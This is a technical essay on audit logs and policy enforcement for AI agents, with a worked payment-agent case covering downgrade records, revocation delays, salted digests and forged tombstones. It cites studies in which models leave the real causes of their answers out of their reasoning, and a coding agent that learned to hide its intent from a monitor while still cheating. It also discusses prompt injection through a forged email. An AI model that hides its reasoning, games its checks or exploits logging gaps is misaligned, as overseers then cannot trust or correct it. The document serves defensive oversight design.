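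This is the undecidable outcome, ⊥, and Nian and colleagues prove the general case in a few lines. A rule is decidable only if the relevant records together contain every field it requires, so it is undecidable if any required field is missing from all of them. The paper describes this as "not a deep result", but the practical effect is large because omitting one field makes every rule that requires it undecidable. If three of the firm's ten rules require the approver's identity and the log omits it, the firm can decide at most seven from the log.

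The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the recorder logged the approver for only one payment, the field would appear in the log, but no one could tell whether the other payments complied with the rule. Which fields are required also depends on the case. A €500 payment complies with a rule about approvals above €10,000 whether or not the log names an approver.

A log that follows a published format may not show whether a firm's own rules were followed. Sharif's 12 mandatory fields include neither the approver nor the rule version. The format also stores a digest of each tool call's parameters instead of the amount and account number, so a conforming log could still not show by itself whether a payment exceeded the limit. The firm has to store the parameters separately and link them to the log by `record_id`.

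### What the 8.3-millisecond test measured

Yuan and colleagues' test of Aegis, which Nian and colleagues cite, is the main evidence that firms can check and record every call without slowing their agents. Aegis extracts all the text from a tool call, searches it for 22 patterns typical of attacks and checks the call against the operator's rules. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds.

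The calls ran on a local installation, so an enforcement point in another data centre would add more delay. The measurement steps listed in the paper also don't include signing or storing the audit record, but Sharif's estimate of 2 milliseconds suggests that including them would make little difference.

Almost half of the 48 curated attacks that Aegis blocked were malicious database commands or prompt injections. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them ordinary database queries containing the word "OR", which also occurs in a common attack. At that rate, an agent that made 10,000 similar calls a day would set off about 120 false alarms.

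The team took the attacks from documented techniques, which the 22 patterns are also designed to detect, and warns that Aegis may miss new variants. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would still be consistent with missing about 6% of real attacks. The paper by Nian and colleagues shares two authors with the Aegis paper and lists their reliance on their own tools as a limitation.

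The test also covers a different kind of harm from the invoice case, because five payments of €9,600 contain no suspicious text. Aegis expresses its rules in JSON Schema, which describes what one piece of data may look like, so a rule can't add up several payments. The firm would have to calculate the running total separately and supply it as a policy input.

### Who writes the record

The agent runtime can record the most about the agent's work, including the model's output, calls between sub-agents and the use of local tools. But a faulty or hijacked agent that writes its own log could leave out its mistakes. Kühlewind and Birkholz regard such records as useful for monitoring but not as proof for a third party. Sharif's draft lets agents with no identity or only a self-signed one keep their own logs, but recommends a separate recorder once an authority has signed the agent's identity.

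This recorder is often a gateway that also acts as the enforcement point. It logs each request before forwarding it and signs the record with its own key, which the agent doesn't have. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is plausible if the agent made the mistake, but the accounting firm runs both the gateway and the agent, so a party with something to hide may still control a gateway that is independent of the agent.

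The bank can log what it received and what it did. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to record each request as it arrived at their boundary, not as the agent reported it. The bank's log won't contain requests that the gateway denied, because they never reached the bank, and it won't show the firm's rules. A service may refuse to keep records, or all the parties may collude. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture solves neither problem.

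Investigators learn most by comparing the logs. If the bank lists five payments and the gateway lists four, one payment may have bypassed the gateway, or the gateway's record of it may be missing. If the gateway allowed five and the bank received four, the fifth probably failed before reaching the bank. The firm can match the entries by putting its transaction identifier in the payment reference.

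### Whether the model's reasoning belongs in the log

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this seems to explain their actions in a way that identity records don't. Kühlewind and Birkholz include the reasoning in interaction records where the model exposes it. Sharif stores only an optional digest of the reasoning, along with optional figures such as the agent's confidence. In the worked example, the approval has a confidence of 0.97. That number doesn't measure reliability unless someone has compared such scores with actual results.

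A model's written reasoning also calls for caution, because it can omit something that determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answer into test questions. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

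Reasoning can still expose misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a second model check a coding agent for cheating. The second model caught more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when they penalised the agent heavily for suspicious reasoning during training, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

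Both teams studied older models, so their figures may not apply to current agents. The results still suggest that incriminating reasoning is stronger evidence than innocent reasoning. Investigators have a strong lead if the payment agent wrote that it was splitting the invoice to avoid approval, but if it wrote that the supplier accepts instalments, they still have to ask the supplier.

A firm that keeps the model's reasoning should label it as the model's own statement. The reason for the policy decision belongs in a separate field, which the enforcement point fills in from the rule it applied. A digest of the reasoning is useful only if someone also keeps the full text.

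### Using OpenTelemetry and Open Policy Agent

Firms can build part of this record with tools they already have. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source program that evaluates rules. For the frame maker's payment, its decision log can include the policy inputs, the rule version, the decision and an identifier for that decision. But OPA only answers queries from the enforcement point, so its log can't show whether the enforcement point enforced a denial or what the bank did next. If the recorder copies OPA's identifier into the pre-execution record, investigators can connect the decision to its enforcement and result.

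OpenTelemetry is an open standard for traces, and its conventions for generative AI define common names for details of model calls, agent runs and tool calls. It represents each operation as a span with start and end times. Software normally exports a span only when the operation finishes, so a span has the same weakness as any other record written afterwards. Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces, and the conventions make recording the content of prompts and tool arguments optional because it may be sensitive.

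Traces can still add detail to an audit log. Microsoft includes an optional field for the OpenTelemetry trace identifier, which lets an investigator go from an audit record to the full trace. Kühlewind and Birkholz see W3C Trace Context, a standard for passing such identifiers between services, as a possible basis for linking audit records, but it would first need extensions for identity, delegation and authorization. The accounting firm can use the shared identifier now, as long as it writes its audit records separately and exempts them from sampling.

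## Recording downgrades in identity, policy and oversight

An audit record describes one event, but its value as evidence depends on the state of the whole system at the time. A record that reads "Limit check passed, payment allowed" is weaker evidence if the enforcement point was using outdated rules, or if the agent had lost its certificate and was logging in with a shared key. A downgrade is any change during operation that weakens an agent's identity proof, policy checks, oversight or logging. Some downgrades are sensible, since a firm may prefer outdated rules to a day without payments. The log still has to show when each downgrade began and ended, because the records of individual payments look the same whether or not one is in effect.

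### Kinds of downgrade

Identity proof weakens when a credential fails and the software finds a substitute. If the firm's identity server is down when the payment agent's certificate expires, the runtime might sign a certificate for itself or go back to an old API key. The payments continue, but the records no longer prove which program made them. Sharif grades this kind of proof on a scale of five trust levels:

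- L0: the agent has no cryptographic identity.
- L1: the agent has a key pair, but nobody else vouches for it.
- L2: an authority has signed the agent's identity.
- L3: the agent and the other party have verified each other.
- L4: both have verified each other, with revocation checking and continuous monitoring.

Every record in this format includes the current trust level, and a `trust_level_change` event marks a change of level. The self-signed certificate lowers the payment agent from L2 to L1, and the shared key lowers it to L0. Since Sharif recommends a separate recorder only at L2 and above, either fault can also leave the agent writing its own log.

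The scale measures only authentication, so an agent can still be at L4 when its spending rules have been off all week. The scale also has no step for remote attestation, so an agent can lose this proof of what software it is running without changing level. Kühlewind and Birkholz cover this case by treating missing attestation evidence as a fact worth recording. The record should also give the reason, because an empty field could mean that the machine failed the check, the checking service was down, or nobody asked for evidence.

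Policy checks weaken when the enforcement point can't reach the rule server and uses a stored copy of the rules, which may be out of date. They also weaken when a developer switches the enforcement point from blocking to warning for a test and forgets to switch it back. In both cases every request still receives a decision, so the log entries look normal.

Changes to the model or its tools are harder to classify. If the filter that searches incoming email for hidden instructions times out and the runtime skips it, the agent has clearly lost a check. But if the model provider has an outage and the runtime switches to another model, the replacement may resist forged emails better or worse than the original. The firm may have tested only the original, so it should record the switch and mark its effect as unknown.

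A common oversight downgrade is treating an unanswered approval request as approved. For example, the head of accounts payable may have 30 minutes to answer a request, after which the software allows the action. If she doesn't answer and the log reads "approved", it records a decision she never made. An accurate entry would be "No answer, allowed by timeout".

Logging weakens when the recorder starts keeping only one event in ten, or loses events because its storage is unreachable. By default, Microsoft's toolkit stops trying to export events for 60 seconds after five failed exports in a row. The specification allows it to drop events during the pause, so an agent could make several payments in that minute that are never logged.

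These downgrades often occur together. A single network fault can cut the agent off from the rule server, the approver and the log storage, so the records need a shared incident identifier to show that the downgrades have one cause.

### Narrower permissions are a different change

Kühlewind and Birkholz treat authorization as a state that changes over time, whereas many systems treat it as something the agent either has or lacks. Their approach suits an agent that manages orders for weeks while its approvals change. Their authorization transition records cover first grants, approvals that widen permissions, narrowing, revocation and expiry. By reading these records in order, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment of a run.

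Some of these changes make an agent safer. If the accounting firm lowers the agent's payment limit from €10,000 to €2,000, the agent can do less and every check is as strong as before. This is a narrowing of permissions, not a downgrade. The terms are confusing because Kasselman and colleagues use "downgraded authorization" for reduced authority, and Microsoft's event `RING_DEMOTED` means an agent has fewer privileges. An investigator who searches several logs for words like these will find safety measures mixed with failures.

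A change is a downgrade if it weakens the checks, even if it was deliberate, as when employees switch off the telephone check to clear a backlog. Permissions and checks can also change at the same time, for example when the firm falls back to stored rules but lowers the limit to €500 until the rule server returns. The log needs separate fields for the two changes, so that a reader can see both the lost protection and the restriction that partly made up for it.

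No standards group has taken up the transition record so far. On 6 July 2026, the IETF declined a request for a session on this auditing work, according to the history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026).

### The fields of a downgrade record

The two drafts supply most of the necessary fields, but neither has a field for the end of a downgrade or for what the agent did during it.

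| Field | Kühlewind and Birkholz: transition record | Sharif: lifecycle record | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous state | `previous_state` | `previous_state` (optional) | Which protection the agent lost |
| New state | `new_state` | `new_state` (optional) | Which protection remained |
| Trigger | `trigger` | `trigger` (optional) | Whether a fault, a rule or a person caused the change |
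| Responsible party | `actor` | None | Who made or authorised the change |
| Start | `timestamp` | `timestamp` | The first action in doubt |
| End | Needs a second record | Needs a second record | The last action in doubt |
| Actions meanwhile | None | None | What someone has to review |

When software falls back automatically, no one makes a decision at the time, so the responsible party is the person who approved the fallback setting. The start time is often uncertain, because software usually detects a failure some time after it happens. If a machine proves once an hour which software it is running and fails the 11:00 check, the problem may have begun as early as 10:01. The record should therefore give both the time of detection and the last time the stronger state was confirmed.

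Suppose the accounting firm publishes revision 8 of its payment rules on the morning of 19 November. The new revision requires human approval for the first payment to any bank account registered in the previous 30 days. The enforcement point normally consults the rule server for each payment, but it also keeps a copy of the rules that it refreshes every night, and that copy still contains revision 7. At 14:05 the rule server stops responding, and the enforcement point switches to its copy. The example below adapts Sharif's format to record this switch and the later return to the rule server, omitting several mandatory fields.

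```json
[
  {
    "record_id": "rec-1204",
    "timestamp": "2026-11-19T14:05:20Z",
    "action_type": "lifecycle",
    "outcome": "success",
    "trust_level": "L2",
    "action_detail": {
      "event": "configuration_change",
      "previous_state": "live rules, revision 8",
      "new_state": "cached rules, revision 7",
      "trigger": "rule_server_timeout",
      "downgrade_id": "dg-031",
      "responsible": "head of accounts payable (fallback setting 12)",
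      "last_confirmed": "2026-11-19T14:04:50Z",
      "must_end_by": "2026-11-19T15:05:20Z"
    }
  },
  {
    "record_id": "rec-1231",
    "timestamp": "2026-11-19T14:47:10Z",
    "action_type": "lifecycle",
    "outcome": "success",
    "trust_level": "L2",
    "action_detail": {
      "event": "configuration_change",
      "previous_state": "cached rules, revision 7",
      "new_state": "live rules, revision 8",
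      "trigger": "rule_server_restored",
      "downgrade_id": "dg-031",
      "payments_allowed": 6,
      "review_from": "rec-1205",
      "review_to": "rec-1230"
    }
  }
]
```

The agent made six payments in those 42 minutes. Because the log preserved the facts behind each decision, the firm can check all six against revision 8. Five pass, but the sixth, for €7,300, went to an account registered a week earlier and should have waited for human review, so an employee calls the supplier that afternoon.

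The trust level stays at L2 throughout because the agent's identity was never in question. The outcome is "success" in both records because the switch itself worked, so a search of this log for failures will miss the downgrade. The `must_end_by` field sets a deadline after which the enforcement point stops payments, so that a forgotten fallback doesn't become permanent.

Microsoft's more detailed audit entry has an optional field for the rule version, which the specification describes as a defence against silent policy downgrade. In version 1.0, the entry's hash doesn't cover this field, so someone could change "7" to "8" afterwards and the log would still pass its integrity check. Microsoft plans to include the field in the hash in version 1.1.

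A firm also has to choose whether to record the state in every entry or only when it changes. Recording only the changes takes less space, but if the record of the switch to revision 7 goes missing, a reader will assume that revision 8 applied to all six payments. Sharif's trust level avoids this problem for identity because it appears in every record. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that each request could carry a reference to the current authorization state. If each payment record likewise contained `dg-031`, a reader would know that a downgrade was in force even if the original downgrade record were missing.

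### Stopping or continuing when a check or the log fails

When the rule server fails, the enforcement point can refuse all payments, allow all of them or continue with stored rules. An organisation faces a similar choice when logging fails. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) has long given guidance on this. Its control AU-5 requires the organisation to alert named staff within a set time, and then to take whatever further action it has chosen in advance. The table lists the options in the control and its optional enhancements, with the drawbacks of each.

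| Response to a failed or full log | Cost in evidence | Cost in availability |
|---|---|---|
| Alert staff and carry on | Every event until the repair | None |
| Overwrite the oldest records | The oldest history | None |
| Stop writing records | Every new event | None |
| Switch to a second log | Whatever detail the second log omits | Little |
| Delay or reject traffic above a set volume | Little, if the threshold is right | Some requests wait or fail |
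| Run with reduced functions | Events in functions that continue without a log | The functions switched off |
| Shut down completely | Little after the shutdown | All work |

NIST also defines baselines, sets of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. CSF Tools' *AU-5* shows that all three include the basic control, but only the high baseline includes storage warnings and real-time alerts. None includes traffic limits, shutdown or a second log. Since AU-5 lets an organisation take no action beyond the alert, a system could satisfy this control even in the high baseline and keep working without a log.

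NIST issued a minor update of the catalogue, release 5.2.0, on 27 August 2025. It also plans versions of the controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed no draft of either as of 20 October 2026.

A much stricter rule appears in AIAM-1 (version 0.1, 10 April 2026), a draft specification from AEGIS (2026), which is separate from the Aegis enforcement point. If the system can't produce a signed record of an action, it must deny the action. This applies when storage fails, when the signing key is unavailable and when the chain of records is damaged. Operators must treat such a failure as an emergency. Microsoft's specification, by contrast, forbids logging from delaying a decision.

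The strict rule guarantees that every permitted action is recorded, provided the agent can't bypass the enforcement point. But it applies to harmless actions too, so a full disk would stop the agent from even reading an email. An attacker who can fill the disk can stop every agent that depends on it. AIAM-1 also requires a record of every denial, which the system can't write while the log is down. A practical version would count the refused requests in memory and add the total to the log once logging resumes.

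Stopping an agent whenever a service it needs is down reduces its availability. Suppose the payment agent needs the rule server, the log storage and the signing service, and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, the agent is available 0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time and loses about 26 hours a year. A second log store, equally reliable and independent of the first, would cut the downtime caused by log storage from almost nine hours a year to about half a minute. Two stores in the same data centre would help much less because one power cut could stop both.

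When the log or the rules are unavailable, the accounting firm should use NIST's reduced mode, stopping payments but letting the agent continue to read email and match invoices with a temporary log on the same machine. Paying an invoice 42 minutes late costs almost nothing, while money sent to a stranger may be impossible to recover. An agent that switches off overheating machinery needs a second log instead, because stopping the agent could do more harm than a gap in the log. NIST permits the second log to hold less detail, but if it does, moving to it is also a downgrade.

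### Why silent downgrades are the dangerous ones

Recording a downgrade limits what investigators have to review. On 19 November, they had six payments to review. If the enforcement point had switched to old rules without a record and the firm found out in January, the firm would have to review every payment since someone last confirmed which rules were in use. It might never find out, because each payment record would show a passed check. If an enforcement point silently switches to warning mode, it stops issuing denials, and a manager who sees denials fall to zero may conclude that the agent has improved.

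Attackers can also cause a downgrade deliberately. They can avoid revision 8 by flooding the rule server with requests until the enforcement point falls back to revision 7.

Downgrades were a problem in web encryption first. When a browser and a server connect using TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, they agree on which version to use. In the POODLE attack of 2014, an attacker on the network made connection attempts fail until the browser retried with SSL 3.0, an obsolete version whose encryption the attacker could partly break. The browser and the server both supported a better version, but the browser handled the failures as if the server were too old to use it.

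The TLS 1.3 standard, published in 2018 as RFC 8446, makes such a fallback detectable. When a server that supports version 1.3 receives a request for an older version, it puts a marker in the last eight bytes of the random number in its reply. The marker is the letters "DOWNGRD" followed by one byte that shows whether the connection will use TLS 1.2 or something older. A browser that supports version 1.3 must end the connection if it finds the marker, because the marker means that someone has interfered with the request. In most older key exchanges the server signs the random number, so an attacker can't remove the marker unnoticed. The marker gives no protection with the old RSA key exchange, where the server doesn't sign that number.

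The same method works for agents if the log records the best state available as well as the state in use. Each morning, the rule server could send the recorder a short signed statement that revision 8 is current. A decision made under revision 7 would then stand out, even if the enforcement point reported nothing unusual. Unlike the browser, which can end a bad connection at once, a log can't prevent anything unless a program compares the two versions before the payment goes out.

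### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and end markers

Downgrades in logging are the hardest to record because the component that should report the problem is the one that has failed. If the recorder numbers its records, gaps in the sequence show some of the loss. For example, if record 4,311 comes directly before 4,315, three records are missing.

The recorder has to number each event when it occurs, before the record enters a queue that might discard it. If the storage system assigns the numbers, the surviving records will have no gaps in their numbering to show the loss. A recorder that keeps one event in ten should likewise number all ten. Microsoft requires a counter without gaps for its records of file changes, but the counter rises only when the software captures a set of changes. An unbroken series therefore doesn't prove that the software captured every change.

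Missing records at the end of a log can't be detected from sequence numbers, because no later number follows them. They can be detected if the recorder sends a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals even when nothing happens, and a separate system raises an alarm when the heartbeats stop. Each heartbeat could contain the latest sequence number, the rule revision and whether the enforcement point is blocking or only warning. According to a catalogue from ATO Pathways, some US defence security rules already apply this idea to ordinary servers by requiring a central log server to alert an administrator immediately when it loses contact with a machine.

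The heartbeat interval determines how long a failure can go undetected. With one heartbeat a minute and an alarm after three missed ones, the agent could work unrecorded for about three minutes. These heartbeats add 1,440 records a day, or less than 3 megabytes at 2 kilobytes each, so storage is no reason to choose a much longer interval.

A heartbeat may still be wrong about the enforcement point if it only repeats a configuration file. The firm can test the enforcement point itself by regularly requesting a forbidden €1 payment to one of the firm's own accounts. If the payment goes through, the enforcement point isn't blocking.

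Start and end markers define the bounds of a complete log. In Sharif's format, every session must begin with a record, which should include a digest of the agent's configuration and the tools it may use. The session should end with a record of its duration and the number of records. If the closing record gives 240 and the log holds 237, three are missing. An agent that crashes doesn't write a closing record, so monitoring software should add one marked as a failure. When the agent resumes, it must insert an error record documenting the gap. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, a break in the chain of records must also trigger an alert within an hour.

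If a log records the start of a downgrade but not its end, the agent may still be in the weaker state or the end record may have been lost. Investigators should assume the downgrade continued until a heartbeat or another record shows the stronger state again.

### Revocation signals and their delay

When the firm withdraws an agent's authority, services will keep accepting the agent's requests until they learn of the change. OpenID Shared Signals is a framework for organisations to notify each other of security events. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events that let a receiver reduce the access of people or software as circumstances change. A companion draft from February 2026, *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026), is meant to make different products exchange such events reliably, including session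 revocation and credential change.

Suppose the firm discovers that someone has copied the payment agent's key, and revokes the agent's access at 10:00:00. The notice reaches the payment service at 10:00:05, and the service discards its stored tokens a second later. If the service processed a payment at 10:00:03, it followed the rules even though the agent no longer had valid authority. Kasselman and colleagues forbid the use of invalid tokens and stored decisions after a notice arrives, but they ask only that receivers enforce this "without undue delay" and give no figure in seconds.

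To judge that payment, investigators need to know when the firm revoked access, when the service received the notice and when it enforced the revocation. A single "revoked" timestamp would make the payment look like a failure of the service, or hide the problem completely if the timestamp came from the service's clock at 10:00:06.

The delay can be much longer, because Kasselman and colleagues make subscription to the signals optional. A service that doesn't subscribe may accept a credential until it expires. If the firm revokes a one-hour certificate just after issue, the certificate could still work for almost an hour. The service could instead check the token with the authorization server before every payment. Revocation would then take effect at the next request, but no payment could go through while that server was down.

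The signals can also notify other companies of a downgrade in identity. OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2023), an earlier draft of the profile, includes an event for a change in an identity's assurance level. The event can include the previous level, whether the level rose or fell, and when it changed. The bank could use such a notice to hold payments from an agent that has fallen back to a self-signed certificate.

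If the connection that carries the signals fails, no notice arrives, and the service can't tell the failure from a period with no signals. The connection therefore needs its own heartbeat. A service that loses the connection can no longer check for revocation, so an agent at L4 on Sharif's scale drops to L3, and the log needs a `trust_level_change` record.

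## Deciding what content to keep and who may read it

Records of identity, decisions and downgrades can show that the payment agent sent €48,000 to a stranger, and which checks were working at the time. To find out why it mistook the stranger's account for the tyre supplier's, investigators have to read the forged email, the prompts and tool outputs around it, and any reasoning the model wrote down.

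This content is also the riskiest material to keep. The same mailbox holds other suppliers' prices and an employee's sick note. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, version -01, 31 August 2026) warns that prompts can contain passwords and tool inputs can contain API keys. Reasoning can add sensitive information that nobody supplied. For example, a model that reads a series of cancelled meetings may write that the finance director seems to be ill. Some model providers encrypt the reasoning, so the firm may be storing text that it can't read without the provider's help.

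Published guidance differs on how much content to keep in audit logs. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, wants logs to contain enough, where possible, to audit prompts and reasoning. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records but allows storing them separately.

### Full content, digests or both

| Design | What it can prove while the content exists | What remains after erasure | Main drawback |
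|---|---|---|---|
| Full content in the log | What the agent read and wrote | A gap or an altered record | Everyone who can read the log sees everything |
| Digests only | Whether a copy that someone produces matches the original | The same | Nobody can recover the content from the log |
| Digests in the log, content in a restricted store | What the agent read and wrote, and that nobody has changed it since | That some content existed at that point | The firm must keep two systems consistent |

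If the log holds only digests, the accounting firm needs someone else to have kept a copy of the forged email. That copy must also match the original byte for byte, and a forwarded email usually doesn't, because mail programs change the headers. The firm can reduce this problem by hashing the message text and each attachment separately.

The third design suits most firms. Investigators can read the email when they need it, and the firm can delete it later without changing the log. The firm should still remove passwords before it stores anything. If a password is stored anyway, the firm has to change it as well as delete the text.

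### How guessing reverses a digest

Anyone can recover guessable content from a SHA-256 digest by hashing guesses until one matches, even though nobody can calculate the input from the digest itself. A payment of up to €10,000 has only a million possible amounts in cents, and a laptop can hash them all within seconds. Sharif's `parameters_hash` covers the amount, account number and invoice number together, which makes guessing harder for a stranger, but a former employee who knows the account and invoice numbers only has to guess the amount. The draft's statement that nobody can reverse such a hash is therefore wrong for guessable content.

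The optional `content_fingerprint` field creates a similar problem with passwords, because the recorder computes it before removing anything. If the firm replaces a password in a stored prompt with "[removed]", someone with the cleaned prompt and the original fingerprint can try common passwords in the gap until one produces the same fingerprint.

A secret random value, called a salt, prevents this. For each piece of content *m*, the recorder generates 16 random bytes *r* and logs

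*d* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*),

where ‖ means that one follows the other. An attacker who guesses *m* correctly still has to find *r* among 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possibilities. To prove what the content was, the firm discloses *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *d*.

The salt belongs in the restricted store, because storing it next to the digest would make the contents easy to guess again. Each record also needs a new salt, or identical contents would produce identical digests. Because the salts differ, the firm can't find all payments to one account by comparing digests. If it needs that search, it can use a keyed hash with one secret key for account numbers, but anyone who reads the log can then see which payments went to the same account.

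Blockchains raise the same issue because their records are also meant to be permanent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, under the guidelines unsalted hashes are generally insufficient on a public blockchain, and the hash itself is personal data. A private log has fewer readers, but any of them can guess the data behind an unsalted hash just as easily.

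The position of an outside company that stores only salted digests is less clear. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the EDPB's draft guidelines, also from July 2026, allow the same data to be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. The digests might therefore be anonymous for a company that has no way to get the salts. While the guidelines are still a draft, the accounting firm would be safer treating the digests as personal data everywhere.

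### Erasure requests and their exceptions

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully. Exceptions include data the organisation must keep by law, such as logs with a minimum retention period, and data it needs for legal claims.

Suppose the bicycle maker's finance director changes jobs and asks the accounting firm to erase her data. The firm can probably keep the record of her disputed approval while the two companies argue over the €48,000, but it would struggle to justify keeping a private message the email sub-agent happened to open. The firm therefore has to decide what to keep for each record, and often for each field.

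In 2025, 32 European authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure. TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 3-17 Feb 2026* (2026) reports that many of the authorities found missing or incomplete procedures. Some organisations also struggled to weigh erasure against other rights.

Backups make erasure harder, since a firm may be unable to remove one email from last month's backup. It can instead encrypt each item with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to erase the item. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable, if no copy of the key survives. If the salt is inside the encrypted item, destroying the key also makes the digest in the log useless for testing guesses. PPC Land notes that the data stays unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption, so the firm should also delete the encrypted copies it can reach.

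### Tombstone records

Personal data in the log itself is harder to erase, because each record contains a digest of the one before, and changing a record breaks the next link. Sharif's answer is a tombstone, a record that replaces the deleted one. This one stands in for the decision to hold the €48,000 request, with some fields left out:

```json
{
  "record_id": "rec-0790",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T09:21:03Z",
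  "action_type": "lifecycle",
  "outcome": "success",
  "action_detail": {
    "event": "record_deleted",
    "deletion_reason": "gdpr_art17",
    "deleted_at": "2026-12-01T17:20:00Z",
    "original_action_type": "decision"
  },
  "prev_hash": "77c0...",
  "tombstone_hash": "e19a..."
}
```

The `tombstone_hash` is the digest of the original record. The next record, rec-0791, has the same value in its `prev_hash` field, so a validator can accept the break. But the draft is inconsistent. Under its verification procedure, validators must flag every mismatch as tampering, so two validators could follow the draft and reach opposite verdicts on the same log.

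A tombstone may also preserve more than it should. The draft recommends keeping the `content_fingerprint`, which has no salt, so anyone who can guess the erased content can confirm the guess.

### Can a tombstone hide a record?

Suppose nobody has requested erasure, but an administrator at the accounting firm wants to hide that the enforcement point held the €48,000 request. He copies the `prev_hash` value from rec-0791 into a tombstone, gives "gdpr_art17" as the reason and overwrites rec-0790. The values match, but that proves nothing about the deletion, because anyone who can read the next record can copy its `prev_hash`.

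The draft doesn't require a tombstone to carry a new signature, name an approver or refer to an erasure request. The tombstone keeps the original record's signature, but a validator can't check it, because that requires a hash of the original record without its signature field, and `tombstone_hash` includes that field.

The tombstone shows that something was there, but the administrator controls most of the description. Every tombstone records the outcome as "success", which here replaces the original "escalated". He can also enter a false `original_action_type`, since nothing in the log contradicts it.

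He can even replace several consecutive records with one tombstone. He gives it the `prev_hash` and parent identifier of the first deleted record and the identifier of the last, then copies its `tombstone_hash` from the first surviving record after them. All the links still match, so a reader sees only one deletion. Comparing the log with the session's closing record would reveal this, because that record contains a digest of all the links and usually a count of the records. But neither of the draft's two lists of validator checks includes that comparison.

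So the tombstone rule by itself doesn't stop a dishonest operator. The draft's best protection is its recommendation to keep a second, append-only copy with a different party and compare the two hourly or daily. The draft allows the firm's own compliance team to hold that copy, but an outside auditor would be harder to pressure. The auditor should sign each tombstone only after seeing the erasure request, and the tombstone should give the request's number and the legal ground. It should also keep the original outcome and rule version, which rarely identify anyone. Validators should report tombstones separately instead of counting them as intact records. These measures fail if the firm and the auditor collude.

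A firm needs few tombstones if it keeps personal content out of the chain from the start. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (version -00, 13 April 2026, expired 15 October), computes each link from four values:

link = SHA-256(content digest ‖ previous link ‖ time ‖ agent identifier)

All four stay in a header, so the links can still be checked after the firm deletes the content. The operator's signature can't be, because it also covers the content, so an auditor has to rely on the receipt that an outside custodian issued for the record. The draft doesn't define a procedure for erasure. It also stores redacted values as plain SHA-256 digests, so someone could recover a value by guessing it and comparing the digests.

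### How much storage the designs need

Suppose a large company runs 500 agents that each take 2,000 actions a day, or a million actions a day. With two records of 2 KB per action, one before and one after execution, the log grows by 4 GB a day and reaches about 730 GB in six months. If each action also involves 50 KB of prompts, tool outputs and reasoning, keeping that content adds 50 GB a day, or about 9 TB in six months.

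At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing six months of content would cost about $180 a month, and the records about $15. Cost is therefore a weak reason to discard content, and privacy is a much better one. Compression lowers both figures, and Sharif expects it to shrink audit records to between a fifth and a tenth of their size. The firm has to compress content before encrypting it, because encrypted data barely shrinks.

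Separate encryption keys also take little storage. A million 32-byte keys a day come to 32 MB, or less than 6 GB in six months. However, the 50 KB estimate can be far too low for agents that resend the whole conversation with every model call. The firm can avoid storing duplicate text by saving each message once and referring to it by an identifier.

### Who may read the log, and who checks the readers

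Most readers of the log don't need the content. An auditor can check the links and signatures of records that contain only digests, and a manager counting denials needs only the decisions. The accounting firm can reserve the restricted store for investigators with a case number and require a second person to approve each access. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting especially sensitive material so that only a specific auditor can read it. This keeps it from the firm's own staff, but the material becomes unreadable if the auditor loses the key.

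Birkholz and colleagues also want a record of who read which entries, when and on what legal basis. This access log is itself sensitive, because a series of searches for the finance director's name reveals that she is under investigation. It needs protection and a log of its own readers, but adding a new log for the readers of each log could go on forever. A practical solution is to record only identifiers, give the access log a different administrator, and record every reading of the access log in the access log itself.

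Software that reads the log needs protection too. If an investigator uses a language model to summarise the records, the model will read the forged email, including its hidden instructions. Birkholz and colleagues therefore say that programs should treat logged content as untrusted. A summarising model should have no access to payment tools or to the log's delete function.

### What shared identifiers reveal

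The identifier that connects the records of one job also lets outsiders connect them. If the finance director's agent books a flight, a hotel and a medical appointment under one trace identifier, the three companies could combine their records and learn about her trip and her health. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the information an agent passes on can reveal who took part earlier, how the work branched and roughly how large the job was.

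They propose using a different identifier for each service. The accounting firm could derive each one by hashing its internal identifier, tx-5519, and the service's name with a secret key. The bank would see one value in the payment reference and the account-checking company would see another, but the firm could recompute both. The firm can also replace the delegation chain with an opaque identifier, if it keeps a record of which chain the identifier stands for. An investigator then needs the firm's cooperation to link the records, so the firm has to keep the key and the record of chains for as long as it keeps the logs.

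Even if a log omits content and names, anyone who can see the time and agent identifier of each record can work out how busy the agent is. Emirdag therefore recommends protecting this metadata as strictly as the content.

### Logs that monitor employees

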